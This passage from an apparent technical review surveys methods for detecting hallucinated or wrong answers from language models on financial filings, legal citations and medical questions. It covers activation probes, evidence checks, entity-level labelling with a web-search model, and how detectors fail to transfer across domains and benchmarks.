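Testing on artificial questions can hide the problem. Wang contrasts the loss with a 2025 case study by Soham Mirajkar, in which a probe on GPT-2 XL, a much older model, transferred almost perfectly between two families of questions built from templates. A bank that tests its detector on templated questions could get a similarly good result, then find that the detector fails on questions its staff write.

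### Checking the source instead

Most researchers who work on unreliable answers about financial documents check the answers against evidence instead of looking inside the model. Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026) surveyed the field in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* and found 24 studies with quantitative tests on financial data or workflows. Of the eleven entries in their category for document questions, nine check the answer against evidence, one compares repeated answers, and one estimates uncertainty directly from the model. They don't list the studies in each category, but the last entry is almost certainly Wang's study, which they describe as an example of that method.

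Zhao and colleagues recommend evidence checks as the main method for document questions because no confidence score can show that the evidence was valid. Wang's models always received the right excerpt, but in practice a system might retrieve last year's report or one that the company has since corrected. A model could then do the arithmetic correctly and have good reason to be confident, but its answer would still be wrong.

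Evidence checks can also miss errors. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model reports two figures that both appear in the filing but attaches each to the other's accounting category. A simple check finds both figures in the filing and accepts the answer. Such a check can also miss computation errors, since all the figures in the working are correct. The probe had a large advantage over the output-level signals on these errors, so a firm has some reason to use both the probe and an evidence check. Wang compared the probe only with confidence signals, so nobody yet knows how much it would add to a good evidence check.

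### Who paid for the cheap labels

Numerical questions are close to ideal for training a probe because a program can grade thousands of answers in seconds without an analyst. But Wang got the labels for free only because Chen and colleagues had already paid finance professionals for the answer key. Ordinary crowd workers, who answered only 51% of the questions correctly, could not have replaced those professionals.

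Because the probe doesn't transfer, a firm that asks a different kind of question would have to pay for its own answer key. At FinQA's rates, the roughly 4,900 questions in each of Wang's training rounds would cost about $9,800 and take 280 hours. A large bank could afford this, but it would have to repeat some of the work whenever its questions changed.

FinQA's answer key can also be wrong. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) examined 100 answers marked wrong under the key and attributed 7% of them to an incorrect, incomplete or ambiguous reference. Such faults are particularly likely to end up among the confident errors, because a model that reads the filing correctly every time counts as confidently wrong when the key is wrong. Some of the probe's apparent misses may therefore be correct answers, and its true AUROC could be somewhat higher than measured.

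People can check whether the model or the answer key is wrong by rereading the disputed answers. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which asks questions about company reports, researchers reviewed every model answer that a judge model had marked wrong in a trial run. They corrected the key where the human annotator was at fault. Their human baseline, taken from an earlier result, is 82.8% accuracy, so people also make many mistakes on such questions.

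### Advice without an answer key

Many people want advice from a model rather than a figure from a report. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that about half of its survey respondents had used language models for personal financial advice. A question such as "How much of my savings should be in stocks?" can have a numerical answer, but there is no answer key to grade it against. The outcome is also a poor label for the quality of the advice, because market conditions can make sound advice lose money or reckless advice make money.

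Agreement among repeated answers is also a weaker sign of reliability here. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models what share of financial assets each of 800 real US households should hold in stocks. Sending the same prompt twice moved the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, so the models would look confident by this measure. The study then changed only the client's stated willingness to take risks, using two answers the same person had given to a national survey two years apart. For households whose answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points.

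People often change this answer without any real change in their attitude. In the survey, 41% of respondents chose a different option the second time. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.47, and the other facts about the household explained 21% of the variation. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula from the theory of psychological testing to work out how much of a change in the answer reflects the person's true attitude:

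λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

On this estimate, an adviser should treat a one-step change in the answer as only a third of a step. The formula counts every change over the two years as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews and some people must really have become more cautious. Even so, eight identical recommendations are weak evidence that the advice suits the client, because the uncertainty is in what the client said, as it is when a nurse's question leaves out a detail. Asking again can help. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing caused by a mistaken answer from 33.5 points to 1.9.

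To train a probe on advice, a firm would need experts to say which answers are good, and experts don't always agree. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 open-ended questions from finance and legal professionals, and each question has 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. When two experts judged whether model answers met these criteria, their Cohen's kappa was 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

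Judge models do much worse without detailed written criteria. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), experts graded complete financial models, the large spreadsheets that analysts use to value a company or plan a takeover. A judge model's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.20 when it had only general instructions and at 0.62 when it had the experts' detailed criteria. It still rated the work of language models too highly. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) covers reports that recommend buying or selling a stock. Agreement between judge models and experts on that benchmark ranged from 31% to 80%, depending on the judge.

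Detailed criteria can therefore reduce the grading work, but experts have to write them. Grading everything by hand is impractical. Krumdick and colleagues report that an expert needs more than two and a half hours to grade one spreadsheet. At that rate, 4,900 labels would take over 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Short advice would take less time to grade, but the grader would have to know the client's circumstances, and a second expert might still disagree.

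## Flagging invented names, dates and case citations in legal and medical text

A long legal answer is hard to grade as a whole, but a reader can look up many of its details, such as whether a cited case exists and when the court decided it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to check such details, then trained probes to predict its labels from activations. No published study appears to have had lawyers grade the output of such a detector. Legal researchers have instead tested how confident models are in their own answers, and whether models decline to answer when the right authority is missing.

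### How well models judge their own legal answers

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions about US federal cases. They used court records to check answers to the simpler questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion. On these questions, the calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its errors were more likely to mislead a user who trusted its confidence.

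Some questions rested on a false assumption, for example by asking what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it has never overruled. Llama 2 rejected most of these, but often by wrongly denying that the case or judge existed.

No database lists the central holding of each case, the legal rule it stands for. Dahl and colleagues therefore asked the models for each holding twice and counted an error when the two answers contradicted each other. By this count the models got at least 63% of the holdings wrong. The true rate could be higher, because the count misses errors that a model repeats. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later compared 300 of these answers with the legal database Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as accurate (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

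Those models are out of date, but newer ones still invent citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. They counted a citation as false only if it matched no real case or paired a real reference with the wrong case name, so these rates exclude citations that misstated a real case.

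In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models from autumn 2026 notice when the right authority is missing. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions in which a judge cites an earlier case and states its holding. The dataset hides that statement, and the model has to pick it from five candidates. The judge's own words serve as a free answer key. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. A sixth option was that none of the holdings applied.

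| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | AUROC of the probability of "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 0.856 |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.887 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 0.726 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | – |

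The first four are decision models. The other three returned only an option letter. Demir ran these three at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

In the table, pplx-decider has the best signal, although it picked a holding in more than half of the items where none was right. Its probability of "none" was usually higher on those items than on the others, but often still lower than its probability for one of the holdings. A law firm could correct this by lowering the threshold for "none", but the model would then abstain needlessly more often.

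Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but raised the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was there from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer's real workload would be larger, because someone also has to find an authority for the items where no holding was right.

Models have similar trouble with statutes. When *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave models only part of the material needed to answer a question, GPT-4o recognised that something was missing 72.1% of the time, and HyperClovaX-14B 43.0% of the time.

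### Labels from a model with web search

The tests above give one result per answer, but a legal memo or medical explanation can mix dozens of true details with a few invented ones. Obeso and colleagues therefore labelled *entities*: names, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear start and end in the text, so all its tokens can be given the same label.

The researchers started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual answers, and added about ten times as many of their own. The new prompts include medical and legal questions, requests for answers with references, and 500 prompts about landmark US court decisions. The researchers took these decisions from a Wikipedia list because the models often refused to answer questions about less famous cases. This probably made the legal prompts easier than a lawyer's real questions, since Dahl and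 colleagues found far fewer errors on the most prominent Supreme Court cases than on the rest.

Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labeled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Obeso and colleagues treated the last two labels as "hallucinated".

In one example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the factual background of *Riley v. California*, the 2014 Supreme Court case about searching an arrested person's phone. Claude's notes on six details of the answer were:

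| Detail in the answer | Result of the search | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| 573 U.S. 373 | Correct citation | Supported |
| David Leon Riley | Correct party | Supported |
| San Diego | Correct location | Supported |
| Shooting on 13 April 2010 | It took place on 2 August 2009 | Hallucinated |
| Victim named Jonathan M. Madero | Sources call the victim Webster | Hallucinated |
| BlackBerry Curve 8330 | Sources mention a phone but not the model | Hallucinated |

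The date and the victim's name conflict with the sources, but the phone model is only unconfirmed. The probe learns to flag all three the same way. A lawyer would probably want to know the difference, since an unconfirmed detail may prove true when checked against the trial record.

### Teaching the probe where the error is

The probe estimates the probability *p* that each token belongs to a hallucinated entity. It uses the same linear formula as earlier probes and reads a layer near the end of the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B).

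Training is harder than with one label per answer, because often only part of an entity is wrong. If a person was born in 2003 and the answer has "born in 2002", the words "born in" are harmless. Obeso and colleagues therefore minimise a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − ω) · Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes bad predictions. It equals −ln *p* if the label *y* is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − *p*) otherwise. The first sum runs over all tokens *i*, with a weight *w* of 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest. The second sum runs over entities *s* and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

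Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first part penalises the three low scores, for a total of 6.3 before weighting, which pushes the probe to flag harmless words too. The second part adds only 0.1, because one high score is enough. If the date were right, the second part would add 2.3 for the false alarm on the last token. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the one that reveals the error.

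Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's own layers. Unlike a linear probe, adapters change what the model writes. They lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4% when trained without a penalty on changes to the token probabilities. With the penalty, accuracy was 71.2%, and the detector's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.890.

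### Results on long answers

For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC values were:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Share of errors caught by the probe with adapters at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| LongFact++ (the added prompts) | 0.676 | 0.894 | 0.927 | 78% |
| HealthBench | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
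| MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The legal questions are part of LongFact++ and have no separate result. HealthBench consists of health questions from patients and professionals. The probes were not trained on it, although their training included medical topics. No output-level signal scored above 0.65 on HealthBench.

The researchers applied semantic entropy to long answers by cutting the text off just before an entity, having the model continue it ten times and comparing the continuations. Repeating this for every name and date takes a lot of compute, whereas the probe produces its scores as the model writes.

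Part of the probe's lead could come from its training on labelled answers, which semantic entropy never used. But labels alone do not seem to be enough. When the researchers asked each model whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models on labelled sentences improved it only slightly. Users of a closed model can only ask it, so they would detect hallucinations in long answers much less accurately than with a probe.

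Suppose a memo contains 100 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented. At the LongFact rates, the stronger probe would flag about 14 of the invented details and 8 of the 80 correct ones. A lawyer who checked only the flagged details would look up about 22 instead of 100, but would miss about six invented ones.

### Short answers, other models and early warnings

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but linear probes trained on them only partly transferred to long answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. A developer who wants to check long answers therefore needs labelled long answers for training.

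The labels can at least be reused for several models. Obeso and colleagues applied the detectors of five open models to one another's answers, and the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The detector seems to respond to details that don't fit the information stored in the model reading the text. A hospital could therefore plausibly use an open model to check a closed model's text, even without a patient record to compare it with.

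All the detectors did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may not contain the knowledge needed to confirm a larger model's correct answers. The largest model they tested has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so text from the best current models is presumably harder to check.

A probe can also warn of errors before the model writes an answer. *FacLens* (EMNLP 2025) uses the model's hidden states for a question to predict whether its answer will be factually wrong, much as Wang's probe does for prompts about company filings. A law firm could use the score to send risky questions straight to a lawyer, but unlike the entity probe's score, it wouldn't identify which date or citation to check.

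*FacLens* also found that different models represent questions in similar ways, so developers can reuse a probe instead of building one for each model. This kind of transfer differs from that of a detector that reads a finished answer, because such a detector can react to a wrong name in the text, whereas *FacLens* has to predict the failure from the question alone. It probably works best across models that tend to fail on the same questions.

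### Stopping an answer midway

Because the entity probe works during writing, a system can stop an answer as soon as a token looks invented. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When any token's score passed 0.5, the system stopped and replaced the answer with an admission that it didn't know. For Llama-3.3-70B, the results correspond to these numbers per 1,000 questions:

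| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones, and half of the answers it let through were still wrong. With Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering raised accuracy from 5.5% to 11.3%. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet practical for this use.

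Flagging doubtful details would suit a law firm better than withholding the answer, because a lawyer can look up a flagged citation in a minute or two but has to research a missing answer from the start.

### How far to trust the labels

All the results on long answers depend on Claude's labels, including those on HealthBench, which no doctor graded. In one of their two main checks of the labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person search the web for evidence on 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's verdicts. The person agreed with 84% of Claude's verdicts, but with only 50 entities, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. The paper does not describe the checker as a lawyer or a doctor.

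The second check used reworded Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 200 of 1,000 details in an answer were invented, these rates would produce about 161 correct flags and 126 false ones, so nearly half of the details labeled "hallucinated" would be true.

Claude missed the other 175 planted errors because it never picked them out as entities to check. Training treats such details as ordinary background text, so the probe learns, with a low weight, that they are harmless. The test results leave them out because the AUROC covers only the entities Claude picked out. A lawyer who relied on the probe could therefore miss more errors than they would expect from the published figures.

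The AUROC itself gives a hint about the labels. By the formula for random grading errors used in the section on semantic entropy, wrong labels on 16% of entities would hold even a perfect detector to 0.84:

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.16) = 0.84

The probe with adapters had an AUROC above 0.90 on long answers. Either the labels are better than the 50-item check suggests, or the probe has learned some of Claude's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Using labels from Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, raised the AUROC by about 0.01. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

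In Demir's experiment, Qwen3-8B trained only on Jev's probabilities reached 63.8% accuracy, almost the same as Jev's 63.9%. It also picked up Jev's tendency to choose "none" too often, and did so in 24.6% of the items that had a right holding. When Demir trained it on the judges' own holdings instead, accuracy rose to 74.9% and the wrong "none" answers fell to 7.2%. The untrained Qwen got only 43.6% right, so free labels from a model helped a lot, but labels from experts helped more.

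### Real cases cited for the wrong rule

The biggest gap for legal work is that the probe is meant to detect invented entities, so it can miss a real case cited for the wrong rule. Suppose a memo cites *Riley v. California*, 573 U.S. 373 (2014), for the rule that police may freely search the phone of anyone they arrest. The name, number and year are all correct, but the Court held that police generally need a warrant.

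Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though their labels cover some errors of this kind. Claude had instructions to check that each entity was both real and correct in its context, and it sometimes marked a whole phrase when no single name was wrong. But it also had instructions to look for details that the model had clearly made up and to ignore small technicalities, which can matter in law when they include errors such as a wrong page number.

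Medical answers have the same weakness. In one example from the paper, Llama-3.3-70B recommended lithium for a woman with mania three days after giving birth and called it generally compatible with breastfeeding. Lithium is a real treatment for mania, but Obeso and colleagues point out that the answer overstates lithium's safety for the baby. A doctor would have to judge the whole statement, not just the drug's name.

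A checker has to compare a claim with the opinion to find a misstated holding. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent New York decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. A language model had written the claims, some of them deliberately false. The best models classified up to 97% correctly. They had more trouble recognizing claims that an opinion did not address than claims it contradicted, and plausible but invented precedents caused the largest drop in accuracy.

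The task gets harder when the system has to find the opinion itself. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built a system that let GPT-5 search legal databases. They tested it on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors and on the 300 answers about holdings. It caught 84.4% of the faulty citations overall and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. It averaged 15 steps per excerpt.

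As with company filings, a firm could reasonably use both a probe and a source check. Its lawyers would still have to read and verify every authority they cite, because Demir notes that courts require this whatever tool supplied the authority.

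## What happens when a detector meets a new domain

A hospital that has paid pharmacists to grade a thousand answers about drugs will want to use the detector on other questions, such as those from its dietitians or billing office. Wang's probe lost its lead over simpler signals even when moved from FinQA to TAT-QA, which also covers finance. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied larger shifts by training detectors in six domains, including law and finance, and testing each detector in all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 in a detector's own domain and 0.563 in the others.

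### Neurons that predict errors

These detectors read individual *neurons*. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which computes thousands of numbers from the hidden state. Each of these numbers is the value of one neuron, and each neuron has its own fixed vector. The network multiplies every vector by its neuron's value, adds up the results and adds the total to the hidden state. Vaddi and Vaddi score neuron *j* by multiplying its value *a* by the length of its vector *w*:

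score_j = a_j · ‖w_j‖

A neuron with a value of 0.5 and a vector of length 4 scores 2, and so does one with a value of 2 and a vector of length 1, because both change the hidden state by the same amount. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, which makes 458,752 scores per question.

A logistic regression then learns to predict wrong answers from the scores. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets most weights to zero, so the detector uses only a small set of neurons. The method comes from *H-Neurons* (2025), which found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict wrong answers. It also reported that neurons found with simple questions still predicted wrong answers in specialised domains and on questions about things that don't exist.

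Vaddi and Vaddi gave 1,000 questions from each domain to five open models with three to eight billion parameters each. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the models, with training domains as rows and test domains as columns.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
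| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

A fall from 0.783 to 0.563 removes most of a detector's practical value. If its scores followed bell curves and it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct answers, it would catch about 43% of the errors in its own domain but only 15% in another. Flagging answers at random would catch 10%.

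The legal detectors' scores fell from 0.796 on legal questions to 0.556 on financial ones, and the financial detectors' scores fell from 0.811 on financial questions to 0.595 on legal ones. A firm that trained a detector on trivia because trivia is cheap to grade would get scores of 0.582 on legal questions and 0.617 on financial ones.

Results for individual models vary a lot around these averages. When moved from legal to financial questions, the detector scored 0.406 for Nemotron-Mini-4B and 0.707 for Llama-3.1-8B. Chance explains some of this variation, since the test sets had only 26 to 264 questions. Llama's trivia detector even beat its moral detector on moral questions (0.876 against 0.805), but that test had only 26 questions. In a separate robustness check in the paper, Llama's financial detector scored 0.662 on financial questions, well below the 0.890 in the table. The overall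 drop is more certain, because it was between 0.16 and 0.29 for all five models.

### A change of domain or a change of task?

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, their question sets also differ in what the model has to do:

| Domain | Question set | Task |
|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | Write a short answer |
| Legal | CaseHOLD | Choose one of five holdings |
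| Financial | FinancialPhraseBank | Label a sentence as positive, neutral or negative |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Choose one of four answers |
| Moral | ETHICS | Choose one of two judgments |
| Code | Devign | Decide whether code is vulnerable |

The financial set is a poor substitute for questions about company filings. A model that labels a neutral sentence about quarterly sales as positive has misjudged its tone, and that error has little in common with inventing a revenue figure.

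The best transfer in the table was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. For Mistral-7B it reached 0.873 and 0.845, close to what its detectors achieved on the domains they were trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains rely on structured logical reasoning. The shared format could also explain it, since these are the only two multiple-choice exams in the experiment. A detector that recognises how a model behaves when it is unsure which option to pick would work on both.

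Task format may not fully explain how well detectors transfer between domains. The moral and code sets both require a choice between two labels, yet transfer between them gave only 0.530 and 0.508. This evidence is weak, though, because the code detectors barely worked on code itself.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) better separate the effect of a new domain from that of a new task. They used seven question sets in three formats: short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice. Performance fell when they tested each probe on other sets in the same format, and fell more when the format changed. Part of the drop that Vaddi and Vaddi measured therefore probably comes from the change of task. To isolate the effect of the domain, researchers would have to write legal, financial and medical questions in one format.

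Some detectors did worse than guessing. Nemotron's code detector had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that the same neurons play opposite roles in the two domains. The model's tendency to favour one option could have the same effect. Suppose the model answers "yes" too often on the code questions, so most of its errors there are "yes" answers. A detector can then do well by flagging every "yes". If the model answers "no" too often on the moral questions, the same detector gets the ranking backwards.

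The claim about separate sets of neurons is also hard to establish, because the selection is unstable even within one domain. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector with a different random seed, the two versions shared on average only 47% of the neurons that either used. Two detectors can therefore use different neurons and still detect the same thing. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so the neurons mark errors but do not cause them.

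A hospital doesn't need to settle whether subject or format causes the drop in a detector's performance, since its new questions will probably differ from the old ones in both. The distinction matters more when the hospital collects new labels, because if format causes much of the drop, asking every department's questions in the same format could reduce the grading needed.

### Detectors that learned the benchmark

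Alternatively, a detector may never have worked as well in its original domain as its AUROC suggested. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines ReDeEP, a leading detector on RAGTruth. RAGTruth is a collection of model-written texts in which people have marked statements that the supplied documents don't support. It covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Llama-2-7B made unsupported statements in 86% of the texts based on structured data, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

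ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on the whole collection, but only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. A rule that flags only the texts based on structured data scores 0.71 on the whole collection, although it can't distinguish between texts within a task because it gives them all the same score. The structured data was in a format called JSON, and a linear probe on the hidden states identified without error which prompts contained it. A detector could therefore have scored almost as well as ReDeEP on the whole collection just by recognising JSON.

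Ordinary linear probes did better than ReDeEP, scoring 0.80 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. But when Dubanowska and colleagues moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, none scored above 0.56.

A hospital could make the same mistake by pooling questions from several wards. If the model makes far more errors on intensive care questions, a detector can get a good AUROC just by recognising which questions come from intensive care. The pharmacists may already know that those questions are risky, and the detector would not help them choose which ones to check. Calculating the AUROC separately for each ward would expose the problem.

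Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for faults in how researchers build the benchmarks. They tested 22 detection methods on six collections. Four of these, including a medical and a legal collection, put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt, so a detector can pick up differences in wording that have nothing to do with the model's uncertainty. To measure this, the researchers added a control that compares only the words of the two answers and uses no data from the model.

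These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA probes a single layer, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT probes how the hidden state changes between upper layers.

| Collection | Text-only control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| MedHallu (medical) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common myths) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
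| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| RAGTruth (supplied documents) | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| HaluBench (several fields) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

On HaluEval, the control alone was almost perfect. When the researchers repeated the DRIFT test with answers the model had written itself, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

The medical and legal results are discouraging for a different reason. Both probes performed close to chance, even though they had trained on questions from the same collection and the wording offered clues. Those clues would inflate scores, so they can't explain such low ones. Each probe had only about 400 training examples, but a probe trained on the same number scored 0.91 on HaluBench.

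Probes do best in this study on HaluBench, where they average 0.88 over twelve models. Its prompts don't contain the two answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as free of the fault. But the text-only control scores 0.77 there in their own table, so wording could account for part of the probes' success.

The researchers also tested DRIFT on collections it had not been trained on. A version trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench in this test, 0.52 on the medical collection and 0.48 on the legal one. The medical and legal collections may contain nothing that DRIFT can detect, since versions trained on them scored only 0.40 and 0.48 on their own questions. The drop is therefore not clear evidence of another failure to transfer.

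*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) provides a cleaner medical test. It trained detectors on general questions and tested them on biomedical questions from BioASQ without further training. Ordinary probes on the answer got much worse. A new method, which separates the part of an answer's representation that follows from the question, beat SAPLMA by 0.10 to 0.21 for all four models.

### Signals that carry over

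Some signals do survive a change of questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a very simple probe on trivia. It reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The researchers averaged the hidden states of the questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the others, and took the difference:

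w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question's score is its position along this direction. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe was compared with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier given only the question's text. The probe and the classifier were both trained only on trivia.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
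| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Simple sums | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The text classifier is a useful comparison because it can learn which topics are hard but has no access to the model's activations. It outperformed the probe on trivia for the other five models, but the probe did better on birth years and cities for all six. So the activations contain information about the model's accuracy that is not tied to the topics in the training questions.

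The probe trained on trivia failed on GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, where no model exceeded 0.601. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well, so the activations contained information about those errors, but in a different direction from the one learned on trivia. Questions about company filings look more like GSM8K than like trivia, so a probe trained on trivia may also fail when a bank uses it on those questions.

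The choice of training questions mattered too. Directions learned on the narrower sets, such as the one about medals, often transferred badly, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that some of them reflect quirks of the set they were learned on. Trivia questions probably worked best because they cover so many topics.

In a new domain, a detector may mostly be measuring how difficult the question is. The right answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, who appear many times in any model's training data. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found something similar in programming. Detectors moved from one benchmark to another could still predict fairly well whether a program was correct, largely because they recognised difficult problems. They were much worse at ranking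 programs written for the same problem. In a pharmacy, such a detector could send questions about rare drugs to a pharmacist, but it would not help much with an unusual mistake about a common drug.

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, took a different approach. After the model answers, their program asks it follow-up questions until it has given 20 replies. A probe scores each reply. The final measure, called SpikeScore, is the largest sudden jump or dip in the sequence of scores S:

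SpikeScore = max_k |S_(k+1) − 2·S_k + S_(k−1)|

If three successive replies score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the formula gives |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2. Scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.2. The idea is that models that make something up tend to contradict themselves as the conversation continues.

The formula also suggests why the measure transfers. If a new domain raises all of a probe's scores by the same amount, thresholds on the scores stop working, but SpikeScore doesn't change. Deng and colleagues trained on one of six question sets and tested on the other five, in every combination:

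| Model | SAPLMA | Semantic entropy | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.636 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.662 | 0.787 |

Semantic entropy needs no training, so it can't overfit to a training domain, and it beat the transferred SAPLMA probe for every model. Semantic entropy *probes*, which had transferred fairly well in the experiments by Kossen's team, scored only 0.52 to 0.53 here.

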